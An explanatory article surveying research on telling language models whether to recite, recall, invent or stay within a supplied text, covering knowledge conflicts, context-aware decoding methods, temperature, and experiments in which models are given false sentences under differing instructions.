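# Can language models be told whether to recite, recall, invent or keep to a supplied text?

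## What task modes are and what awareness of them would mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use the same model for jobs with opposite standards, and the standard an output has to meet is its *task mode*. Four examples of task modes are grounding, recall, recitation and invention. A summary of a contract should contain only what is in the contract (grounding in a supplied text). An answer to a general question should draw on what the model learned in training (recall). A famous poem should be reproduced word for word (recitation), and a story should describe things that never happened (invention).

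Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, attributes part of the problem of factual errors to the use of one general-purpose model for different tasks. A made-up detail may be welcome in creative work but should be avoided when somebody wants information. An obvious remedy is to tell the model which task it has. Researchers have tested this many times for the choice between a supplied text and learned knowledge, but much less for recitation and invention.

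### One false sentence, four requests

Suppose a prompt opens with the sentence "The capital of France is London". Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* to study what determines whether a model answers from a text or from what it learned in training. At least four different requests could follow that opening sentence.

| Task mode | Request | Right output | An error in this mode |
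|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the supplied text | What does the text give as the capital of France? | London | Paris |
| Recall | What is the capital of France? | Paris | London |
| Recitation | Recite the opening of the chapter "A Bird's-Eye View of Paris" from Victor Hugo's *Notre-Dame de Paris* | Hugo's words in Hugo's order, his mistakes included | An accurate paraphrase |
| Invention | Write a story set in this France | A new tale in which ministers hurry to London | A story whose government sits in Paris |

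Nobody can grade these outputs without first knowing which mode applies. "London" is correct in the first row and wrong in the second. The paraphrase of Hugo would be a good answer to a question about the chapter, but it fails as a recitation. A cabinet minister with a made-up name belongs in the story and would be a fabrication in any of the other rows.

A prompt does not always show whether the asker wants recall or an answer from the supplied text. "What is the capital of France?" could be a request for either when it follows a sentence that answers it, as a question might in a reading-comprehension exam. Minder and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context" to the prompt. They also give an example from ordinary use. A reader pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, which should come from the article.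 The same reader then asks for criticisms of that argument. This second question calls for a different mode, because an opinion piece can present its conclusion as established fact, and a useful reply has to draw on what the model learned elsewhere.

The best-known division of this kind comes from Yoav Goldberg's online note *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), which lists "(at least) three modes of interaction". In text-grounded use, a person supplies a text with an instruction, such as to translate it or list the chemicals it mentions, and expects the answer to stay within that text. In knowledge-seeking use, the person asks a question, such as what commonly causes flu, and expects a truthful answer from the model's internal knowledge. In creative use, the person asks for a story. Goldberg used the division to argue that training on human-written answers alone encourages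 a model to make up facts. He does not list recitation as a separate mode, though "at least" allows for more than three.

### Why recitation is not recall

Recitation and recall have different standards of correctness, although both seek knowledge from training and use nothing in the prompt. The fact that Hugo published the novel in 1831 can be recalled correctly in any wording. Recitation has to reproduce the original exactly, so changing one word of Hugo's sentence is an error even if it improves the sentence.

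Recitation and recall also appear to be separate abilities. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish *verbatim memorisation* from *factual memorisation*. To test the first, they give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether it produces the rest exactly. To test the second, they ask about facts that the model saw only in documents. The documents describe made-up events, so no earlier training could have supplied the answers. They report that models often learn a fact without memorising any document that states it. Of all their training sets, bare lists of the facts improved question answering the least, while varied documents about the same events improved it more. These results suggest that recall is more than recitation with a little rewording.

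A model can also reproduce a text and still fail to answer a question that the text answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models trained on invented biographies. When the training mixed the biographies with questions and answers about some of the people, the models could answer questions about the rest. When the questions came only in a later stage of training, the models struggled to do this, regardless of size or training time. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, offers a way to reconcile this with the intuition that anyone who can recite a sentence must have memorised its content. On its account, memorising the sentence does imply memorising the fact, but only in a low-level form.

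As a task mode, recitation means reproducing a training text word for word or nearly so, however the model does it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, only for memorised passages that occur many times in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licences. It uses "reconstruction" for predictable patterns that a model can complete without having stored them, and "recollection" for exact copies of rarer text.

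### Two sources and two standards

The text supplied in the prompt, such as a pasted article or a page of search results, is the *context*. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model learned in training and stores in its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call a contradiction between the two a *knowledge conflict*. They also use the term more broadly, for two retrieved documents that contradict each other and for a model that answers differently when a question is reworded. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes all three kinds. The London sentence is an example of the first, which is what the term usually means when used without qualification.

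To build such a conflict, an experimenter must first establish what the model has stored. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as parametric knowledge only if the model gives it under every rewording of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. The experimenter then writes a text that contradicts the stored answer and measures the *context-following rate*, the share of cases in which the model gives the text's answer. A high rate is good if the task was to report the document and bad if it was to answer from general knowledge. Some tasks need both sources, as the criticisms of the opinion piece did.

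Augenstein warns that conflicts of this kind are rare in the documents that search systems actually retrieve, and that synthetic test sets exaggerate how strongly models resist a context. This is a fair caution against applying laboratory rates directly to daily use. But experimenters still have a good reason to build conflicts, because if the context and the weights both give the answer "Paris", nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used.

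An output shows *context faithfulness* if it agrees with the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. It shows *factuality* if it agrees with the world. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts this distinction and notes that some researchers treat the source text itself as the "fact", which gives the two terms the same meaning. A case from *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, shows why the terms should be kept separate. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odourless is factual but unfaithful. Conversely, "London" in the first row of the table is faithful but false.

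A model can recall its training data accurately and still be wrong, because the data can be wrong or out of date. *HalluLens* (2025) restricts "hallucination" to output that disagrees with the prompt or the training data. Under that definition, a model that names last year's champion as the current one because it has seen nothing newer has made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose a scheme that covers most of these cases. An evaluator has to specify a *reference world*, which fixes what counts as true; the part of it that the model can see; and a *conflict policy*, which ranks the sources when they disagree. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. In their opening example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker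 Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would mark this as an error, but someone who works on general question answering would accept it.

In these terms, choosing a task mode means choosing a reference world and a conflict policy. This description fits grounding and recall well. For a story, the reference world is the one the request sets up, and most of its contents do not exist until the model writes them. The description fits recitation only awkwardly, because the claim to be checked is "these are Hugo's words", which the output never states. Liu and colleagues concede that no ranking of sources is correct for every task. The ranking has to come from outside the text, usually from the person who asks.

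Skill in one mode is also a poor predictor of skill in another. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored models separately on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document and on short factual questions answered without one. OpenAI's o3 got 36.2% on the first test and 57.1% on the second, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus got 62.1% and 30.6%. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between one model's two scores means little, but difficulty less easily explains why Claude did better than o3 on the first test and worse on the second.

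### How one mechanism comes to serve all four

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, then the program picks one and repeats the process. *Pretraining* runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The procedure is the same for encyclopaedia entries, novels and contracts. Goldberg writes that a pretrained model given a question may produce an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important. All three are plausible continuations because they occur in real text.

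*Post-training* narrows the range. It usually begins with imitation, in which people write example requests and good answers, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers to a request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The RLHF Book, a textbook on these methods, explains that they are attractive because what people want is hard to write down. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training shifts the weights towards those that score well. The scores can come from human judgements or an automatic check. Goldberg counts preference methods as reinforcement learning too, because both use an outside score. Each of these stages can reward the right behaviour for a mode without naming the mode.

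### Signals, and three senses of "aware"

A *mode signal* is anything added to tell the model its task mode, and it can take four forms.

- An instruction states the mode in ordinary words, as "Ignore the context" does.
- A special token, or *control code*, is a marker that developers place in the training text so that it can later select a kind of output.
- A decoding setting changes how the program picks from the model's probabilities, for instance by making it take the likeliest token every time.
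- An edit to the internal state changes the numbers that the model computes while it runs; when the edit adds a vector to them, researchers call it *steering*.

To say that a model is "aware" of its mode can mean three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Awareness of a task mode can mean that some part of the model's internal state takes one value for "use the text" and another for "use what you learned", across many texts and questions. The consistency matters because any two prompts that differ by a word produce some difference in internal state. Minder and colleagues report such a consistent difference in models that do well at their task, and they could steer models between the two sources by changing that part of the state.

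Awareness can also mean that behaviour follows the signal. Testing only one instruction cannot show this, because a model that always copies from the context would seem to obey an instruction to use it. Minder and colleagues therefore count an item as correct only if the model gives the text's answer under one instruction and the learned answer under the other, so a model that always copies scores zero. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five recent models the same false sentences under two instructions. When told to rely only on the document, the models followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, all five followed it less often, but the rate still ranged from 6% to 71%.

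Finally, awareness can mean that the model reports its mode correctly. When asked afterwards whether "London" came from the text or from training, it names the source it actually used.

Each of these can hold without the others. A consistent internal difference may have no effect on the output. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge in general, that a model could represent a situation very well internally and still make false statements about it. Behaviour can follow a signal through many separate habits, one for each familiar phrasing, without a common internal marker of the mode. Reports most easily occur without the others, because "According to the document" is a stock phrase that a model can print in front of an answer the document does not contain.

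None of the three implies consciousness. An office printer in draft mode holds the setting in memory, prints paler pages, and shows "draft" on its panel, and nobody takes this as evidence that it is conscious. The panel can also show the wrong mode while the pages print correctly.

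## Probability models of mode and the decoding methods built on them

Pretraining text carries no label for its task mode. A novel and an encyclopaedia entry can both open with a sentence about Paris, and a model that predicts the next word well in both has to use the words so far as evidence of which kind of text it is continuing. A simple way to describe this is to treat the mode as a hidden variable and the output as a weighted average over its possible values:

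p(y | x) = Σₘ p(m | x) × p(y | x, m)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and m is a mode. The sum runs over all modes. The factor p(m | x) is the probability that a prompt like this one belongs to mode m, and p(y | x, m) is the probability of the output if it does. Statisticians call this weighted average a *mixture*.

The formula adapts one from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why a model that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. They propose that every training document has a hidden *concept*, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A model must infer this concept to continue the document, and it makes the same inference when given a prompt.

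Each example in the prompt then multiplies the odds of the right concept against its rivals. If every example favours the right concept by three to one, even odds become 243 to 1 after five examples, and the average over concepts is nearly the same as the right concept's prediction alone. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit of many examples, provided that the examples distinguish the concepts by more than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure the difference. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining data exactly and that the data come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are much simpler than language. They found the predicted behaviour in small networks trained on such data, but also found that larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which a theory of the data alone cannot explain.

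Their concepts are not task modes, and they did not study conflicts between a document and memory, so applying their formula to modes is an analogy. Their guarantee also needs many examples, while a user who wants recall typically types one instruction.

### What a single instruction can do

Suppose a prompt contains "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital. Suppose its wording makes the odds of "grounded" mode against "recall" mode 3 to 2, so grounded mode has a probability of 60%. The user then adds "Ignore the context", an instruction we assume is 20 times more likely to appear before a recalled answer than before a grounded one. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 3 to 40, and the probability of grounded mode falls to 3/43, or about 7%. If the model outputs "London" 95% of the time in grounded mode and 2% of the time in recall mode, the overall probability of "London"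 falls from 58% to about 8%.

The formula predicts that a mode signal shifts the odds without guaranteeing a mode, and that the same words will work in one prompt and fail in another. If the prompt had initially favoured grounding by 99 to 1, the same instruction would have left the probability of grounding at 83%. Different starting odds could partly explain why the five models in Jeripity Venkata's test differed so much when told to use their own knowledge, though the test does not single out this explanation. The way the program picks tokens also matters. If it always picks the most likely one, it never outputs "London" when that token has an 8% chance, and the signal looks perfectly reliable until a prompt makes the unwanted answer the most likely.

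One objection is that the network may compute a compromise between modes instead of choosing one. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) distinguishes averaging over all concepts from predicting with only the most probable one. Either way, each complete answer is one that some mode would have produced. A compromise would be an answer that no mode would have produced, and such answers exist. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), Lou, Hu and colleagues gradually pushed models' internal states from one source towards the other, and individual replies became mixed or hesitant partway through. Because these states were artificially altered, the finding does not settle what happens in ordinary use.

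Adding a "hesitant" mode to the list could rescue the formula, but with enough modes the formula can fit any behaviour. It makes testable predictions only if researchers fix the modes beforehand and measure how the model behaves in each. It is safer to read the formula as a way of keeping track of evidence than as a description of what the network does.

### Conditioning on the mode directly

If the desired mode is known, there is no need to leave it to inference. Bayes' rule gives the distribution for grounded output as

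p(y | x, grounded) ∝ p(y | x) × p(grounded | y)

where ∝ means "proportional to": the program computes the right-hand side for every candidate and rescales the results to sum to one. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, built an early decoding method on this form, which earlier researchers had used to control sentiment and style. A separate classifier estimates how likely an output is to be grounded in a reference text. If the language model gives Paris 0.5 and London 0.4, and the classifier scores them 0.05 and 0.95, London ends up with 94%.

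Groundedness is a property of a finished text, but the program has to pick one token at a time. Choi and colleagues therefore trained their classifier to mark every token before the first unsupported one as grounded, and every token from there on as ungrounded. They made the ungrounded examples by pairing an answer with the wrong reference text, or by having a model finish a half-written answer from the wrong text. A tree search then tried several continuations before choosing each token. The method did better than ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 on some measures of dialogue and summarisation, but it needed an extra trained model and many trial continuations.

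### Context-aware decoding

A cheaper design from the same year gets the groundedness score from the language model itself. In *context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the program runs the model twice for each token, once with the supplied text c and the question x, and once with the question alone. The run without the text stands for parametric knowledge. Dividing one probability by the other shows how much the text has raised or lowered each candidate, and the method multiplies the ordinary probability by this ratio raised to a power a:

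score(y) ∝ p(y | x, c) × [p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]^a = p(y | x, c)^(1+a) / p(y | x)^a

By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to the probability of the text given the question and the answer, so it serves the same purpose as the KCTS classifier. "London" has a high ratio because someone who gives London as the capital is much more likely to have been reading a text that says so.

Suppose Paris has probability 0.9 without the text and 0.5 with it, and London has 0.02 without it and 0.4 with it. At a = 1, Paris's score is 0.5² / 0.9 = 0.28 and London's is 0.4² / 0.02 = 8. The table gives each city's share of the total score for five values of a, ignoring all other candidates.

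| a | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (memory alone) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 (ordinary decoding) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The single number a therefore sets how much the model relies on memory or context, and in this example London overtakes Paris at about a = 0.06. Shi and colleagues used only positive values, 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts. One of their tests was NQ-Swap, which uses real search questions but replaces the answer in each supporting document with a random name of the same type. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. They also used MemoTrap, one of the few tests of whether adjusting a can counter recitation. In it, the model must give a proverb a new ending, such as "early" after "Better late than". The same model's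 score rose from 25.8% to 50.6% with the method.

The division can give junk tokens high scores. For example, a junk token with probability 0.01 when the text is present and 0.00001 when it is absent would score 10 at a = 1 and beat London. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that high settings made Mistral-7B produce strings of underscores and fragments of website boilerplate. Llama-3-8B kept generating after the answer and copied whole sentences from the document, while Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early and cut "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".

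### Setting the number from the measured disagreement

A fixed a does most of its harm when text and memory agree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, tested Llama-3-70B on NQ-Swap and on a companion set in which they had written the model's own answer into the document. Setting a = 1 raised accuracy on the conflicting documents from 51.6% to 79.6% but lowered it on the agreeing documents from 88.2% to 64.0%. The method reshuffled the leading candidates about equally in both sets, although agreement should in theory make the ratio close to 1 and leave the output unchanged.

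Their remedy sets a new value of *a* at each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Accuracy became 62.8% on the conflicts and 86.4% on the agreeing documents, so the change avoided most of the harm but gave up more than half of the benefit. On five ordinary question sets with Llama-3-8B, the adaptive method averaged 62.6%, compared with 59.2% for a fixed value of *a* tuned separately to each set and 62.9% for ordinary decoding.

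Other versions differ mainly in how they detect a conflict. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) sorts candidate tokens into conflicting and non-conflicting groups and scores each group by a different rule. *CoCoA* (2025) blends the two runs with a weight that depends on their divergence and on each run's confidence.

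Of these methods, CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), comes closest to letting a user set the balance between text and memory. It compares the *entropy* of the two runs, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over candidates. If adding the text makes the model less certain about a token, the method treats this as a conflict and reweights that token, leaving all others unchanged. A cut-off to the top candidates excludes implausible ones. A setting from 0 (text) to 1 (memory) controls the weights. On questions with false documents, among Llama-3-8B's answers that matched either source, it moved the share that matched memory from 9.9% to 71.9%, compared with 43.5% under ordinary decoding.

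That range is wide but does not extend to either extreme. Even at the full memory setting, 22.5% of the outputs matched the false document. Lou and colleagues later compared CK-PLUG with their own method on Llama-3.1-8B. CK-PLUG raised memory answers from 33.7% to 54.5%, but document answers only from 49.4% to 53.4%.

CK-PLUG can also set its weight automatically from the two entropies. In tests with unaltered retrieved documents, the gains for Llama-3-8B were small, for instance from 45.2% to 46.5% on search questions and from 43.1% to 46.7% on questions that need several documents. On fact-checking, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 86.1%.

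Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, predict whether the supplied text conflicts with the model's memory before choosing how to decode. A small classifier makes this prediction from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Predicted conflicts go to an adaptive form of context-aware decoding, and everything else goes to ordinary decoding. On their own benchmark, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 74.8% where text and memory conflicted and from 78.1% to 87.3% where they did not. The classifier was right 84.7% of the time. Replacing it with random routing cut overall accuracy from 81.1% to 71.5%, and training it on one dataset and using it on another usually lowered accuracy by a few points.

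Absolute scores in this literature are not very reliable. Three groups ran Llama-3-8B with a = 1 on Natural Questions, the unaltered source of NQ-Swap. Jiang and colleagues report 15%, Wang and colleagues 36%, and Zhou and colleagues, who had GPT-4o grade the answers, 51%. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since the method did worse than ordinary decoding in all three cases. In 2023 it had done better than ordinary decoding for LLaMA, raising the 30-billion-parameter model from 23.8% to 34.0%. The most likely explanation is that the older model underused its documents and the newer one does not, so pushing the newer model towards the text often corrects for a problem it doesn't have.

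### No term for truth

The formula uses the probability of an answer with and without the text, but has no term for whether the text is true. Jiang and colleagues show the effect of this limitation with a benchmark, built separately for each model, that pairs facts the model reliably recalls with false documents. With ordinary decoding, Llama-3-8B kept its correct answer in only 4.5% of these cases. Context-aware decoding reduced this to 0.75%, and with Wang and colleagues' adaptive version it was 3.25%. Because the adaptive a can never fall below zero, it can change how strongly the method shifts answers towards the text but cannot shift them away from it.

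Jiang and colleagues therefore let a go negative. Their rule favours the text if the most probable token has a higher probability with the text than without it, and favours memory otherwise. Llama-3-8B then kept 33.25% of its correct answers, and the three other models kept between 16% and 23%. On documents that correct a mistaken memory, Llama-3-8B also improved, from 59.5% to 75.0%, while the other three lost between two and four points. This is progress on factuality, but the models still lost most of their correct answers. Confidence is also a weak indicator of truth, because a clearly written falsehood can lead a model to assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

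A more basic problem is that no comparison of the two distributions can reveal whether the user wants recall or grounding, because both modes can produce the same pair. In the London example, where the top probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5 once the text is present, the rule would pull towards memory and answer "Paris", which is right for recall but wrong for grounding. A value of a that somebody sets on purpose is a mode signal, and computing a from disagreement replaces that signal with a guess about which source deserves more weight.

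No single value of a suits every case. When Wang and colleagues tuned a for each dataset, the best value they found was 0.25 for three datasets and 0.5 for the other two, well below the 1 that suits NQ-Swap. When Jiang and colleagues raised a from −1 (memory alone) to −0.25 (just short of ordinary decoding), Llama-3-8B's success with documents that corrected it rose from 2% to 71%, but its resistance to false ones fell from 92% to 18%.

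These methods also require extra computation. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that context-aware decoding takes twice as much computation as ordinary generation because it runs the model a second time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.50 seconds per question for the basic method, 0.96 for their own and 2.4 for the entropy-based sorting of tokens. All of these methods need the model's probabilities, so they cannot run on a service that returns only text.

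### Why temperature is not a mode signal

Context-aware decoding removes one source and measures the difference. Invention has no single source to remove, and people who want more inventive output usually raise the *temperature*. The program divides the model's raw scores by this number, t, before converting them to probabilities, which is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. Values of t above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it.

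Raising the temperature flattens the next-token distribution by the same rule whether the next token is a city, a comma or an invented name. Temperature also never changes the order of the candidates, which a mode signal must be able to do. If Paris has probability 0.5 and London 0.4, London's share of the two is 44% at t = 1 and 47% at t = 2, and it cannot pass 50% at any temperature.

Temperature can still ruin an output without changing its mode. Suppose a model gives each correct next token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01. At t = 1 it reproduces 200 tokens without an error about 13% of the time, and at t = 2 it practically never does. Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to choose whatever it already rated highest, which may be a paraphrase rather than the memorised text.

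Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested the popular belief that temperature controls creativity. They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, compared the stories by computer, and had people judge some for novelty, typicality, cohesion and coherence. Higher temperature went with slightly more novelty and, more strongly, with less coherence. It had no relationship with cohesion or typicality. The computer comparison did not show that higher temperatures drew on different parts of the model's repertoire. The study used one model and one prompt, and the program could pick only from the 50 likeliest tokens, so the exact strength of these relationships may differ in other models. In the baseline, the program took the likeliest token every time and the model still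 wrote a story because the prompt had requested one, which counts against temperature as a switch for invention.

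## Experiments that tell a model in words which source to use

Most people who use a language model cannot edit its internal state or change how it picks tokens. They can only tell it in words whether to recite, recall, invent or keep to a supplied text. To judge what such an instruction achieves, we have to compare the model's output with what it would have produced without the instruction.

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, measured this default in a preprint of May 2026. The preprint separates three situations that earlier work had mixed together: a text stands alone in the prompt, a text competes with an answer the model has already given, or the task names the source to use. The 450 questions came from PopQA, a set built from the Wikidata database, and most ask about creative works, such as who directed a film. They were split evenly between obscure, middling and famous subjects,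 based on how often people view the subjects' Wikipedia pages.

Each model first answered a question on its own, then answered it again with one false sentence in front of it, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (Gus Trikonis directed it), and no instruction about which source to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, DeepSeek V3 96% and Llama 4 Maverick about 85%.

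These rates somewhat overstate how readily models abandon facts they learned in training. Without the sentence, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the supplied name often replaced an answer that would have been wrong anyway. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed the sentence 98.7% of the time on famous subjects, where their own answers were presumably most accurate. Only Llama clearly resisted on famous subjects, following the sentence for 72% of them, compared with 95% of obscure ones. Some of this resistance was reasonable, because the names were chosen at random. One sentence, for example, gave an Assyrian king of about 1800 BC as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

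### Why early studies disagreed about the default

The default looked quite different in 2021, when Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues published *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions with a supporting passage and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, usually of the same type. In one altered passage on the First World War, the United States declared war on Taiwan. A model asked whom the United States fought could still reply "Germany". The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. They then counted the replies that matched either the old name or the new one, and called the share that matched the old name the memorisation ratio.

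The ratios that Longpre and colleagues report vary too much for one number to describe them, though Jeripity Venkata sums up their result as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time. A version of Google's T5 model trained on search questions had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its own training set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in that set. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

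Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the theory of hidden concepts, found the opposite. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, they reported that ChatGPT followed false passages about 96% of the time. The same models could either follow a passage or keep to their own answer, depending only on how the team had made the passages. When the team swapped names in a text, as earlier work had done, they got passages such as one in which London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.". In the second method, they chose a false answer and had ChatGPT write supporting evidence from scratch. One such passage says that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the government's website and places the royal palace there.

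When given two passages of this kind and none supporting its remembered answer, ChatGPT kept that answer in 3.7% of the replies that matched either source. The other 96% matched the passages. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer in 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 in 15.8%.

The difference probably comes from how coherent the passages are. After a swap, the rest of the passage still points to the original answer (the Washington Monument is a strong hint), whereas a freshly written passage contains no such clues. Jeripity Venkata attributes the whole gap between the two studies to coherence. The comparison by Xie and colleagues supports coherence as a cause, because it keeps the models the same, but it is unlikely to be the only one.

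The T5 models had trained on passages fetched by a search program, many of which did not contain the answer. Longpre and colleagues found that the worse the search had been during training, the more a model later ignored its passage, which is reasonable when passages are unreliable. ChatGPT was trained differently, and the prompt also told it to answer from the evidence, so the 96% does not reflect its default behaviour alone. The two results come from a model fine-tuned for one task and chat models from early 2023, so neither should be quoted as the behaviour of current systems.

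### When the model's own answer is in the prompt

Xie and colleagues also showed models two passages at once, one supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it. ChatGPT's share of remembered answers rose from 3.7% to 43.0%. The order of the passages strongly affected some models. Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

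Jeripity Venkata set up a similar contest without a second passage, in two ways. The first was a single message that reminded the model of its answer to the bare question ("You said ..."), gave the false sentence and asked again. The second was a short conversation in which the user asked the question, the model's earlier answer appeared as its own turn, and the user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the planted answer.

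| Model | False sentence alone | Reminded of its answer | Own answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

For Claude and GPT-5.5, most of the drop came from famous subjects. In the conversation, both models still followed the false sentence for about 95% of obscure subjects, but Claude followed it for only 72% of famous ones and GPT-5.5 for 71%. All five models followed the false sentence less often when the subject had more page views, although the trend for Gemini was too weak to hold under every way of counting.

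The preprint concludes that a model defends an answer it gave in its own turn more than one that somebody attributes to it. The printed prompts allow a simpler explanation, because only the conversation includes a warning that a new source disagrees. That warning could make a model more careful wherever its earlier answer appears. DeepSeek's low figure also needs caution, because about a quarter of its replies in the conversation matched neither answer, so it did not always keep its own answer when it rejected the planted one.

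None of these prompts named a mode, yet they changed some models' scores by more than ten points. Anyone who tests an instruction therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

### "Only the document" against "your own knowledge"

Jeripity Venkata told the model in words which source to use for 100 of the questions. One prompt told it to answer "Based ONLY on the following document" and to use no prior knowledge. The other told it to answer from its own knowledge, warned that the document might contain errors, and repeated, "Use your own knowledge, not the document." Both prompts contained the same false sentence.

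With the document-only instruction, every model's context-following rate was 100%. The published rates for the own-knowledge instruction leave out the many replies that matched neither answer. The preprint also gives separate rates for obscure, middling and famous subjects, based on all replies. The counts below, out of 100 questions for each model, come from combining the two sets of figures.

| Model | Published rate | Planted answer | Answer scored as the model's own | Neither |
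|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The last column includes replies in which the model declined to answer, hedged or named somebody else, and replies in which the automatic scoring missed a short surname. Many of these replies may follow the instruction, since "I don't know" is a good answer from a model that is told to use its own knowledge and has none. Gemini avoided the planted answer 94 times but gave an answer that counted as its own only 45 times, so its 11.8% does not mean that it recalled its own answer in the other 88% of cases.

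The 100% for the document-only instruction is weak evidence that the instruction controls the models, because most of them already followed the document nearly all the time. The change between the two instructions is better evidence, and it was 94 points for GPT-5.5 and 29 for DeepSeek. For the three commercial models, a few words had a very strong effect, larger than any other in the preprint.

The other two often followed the document even when plainly asked to set it aside. DeepSeek adopted the planted answer on 63 of these 100 questions when told to rely on what it knew, and on 53% of the full set when its own answer was in an earlier turn. The samples differ in size, but DeepSeek's own earlier answer seems to have protected it at least as well as the instruction did.

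Missing knowledge explains part of the failure. If a model has stored nothing about an obscure film, the planted name is the only answer available to it. Llama's failure rate fell from 56% on obscure subjects to 27% on famous ones, and DeepSeek's fell from 76% to 39%. Missing knowledge is less likely to explain the failures on famous subjects, though the experiment did not check whether the model knew the answer to each question.

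### Testing only what the model believes

*Task Matters*, which appeared in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, deals with this problem by building a separate question set for each model from answers that the model gives consistently. The sets range from 177 questions for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, to 7,250 for GPT-5.2. The researchers then put the same conflict into four types of task:

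- copying the sentence that answers the question, which needs almost no knowledge;
- answering from the passage alone;
- answering from memory alone, with the passage as a distraction;
- combining both sources and giving both answers.

A further setting supplies two opposing passages, as a search system might, and expects the model to report both views.

The plausible contradicting passages come from collections of questions on which real texts support different answers. For example, one text gives fishing as the usual occupation in Kodimunai, a village in India, and another gives fields such as medicine, engineering and trading. If a model's own answer is fishing, the second text contradicts it without being obviously false. An editing model then wrote less plausible contradictions, such as a passage that attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

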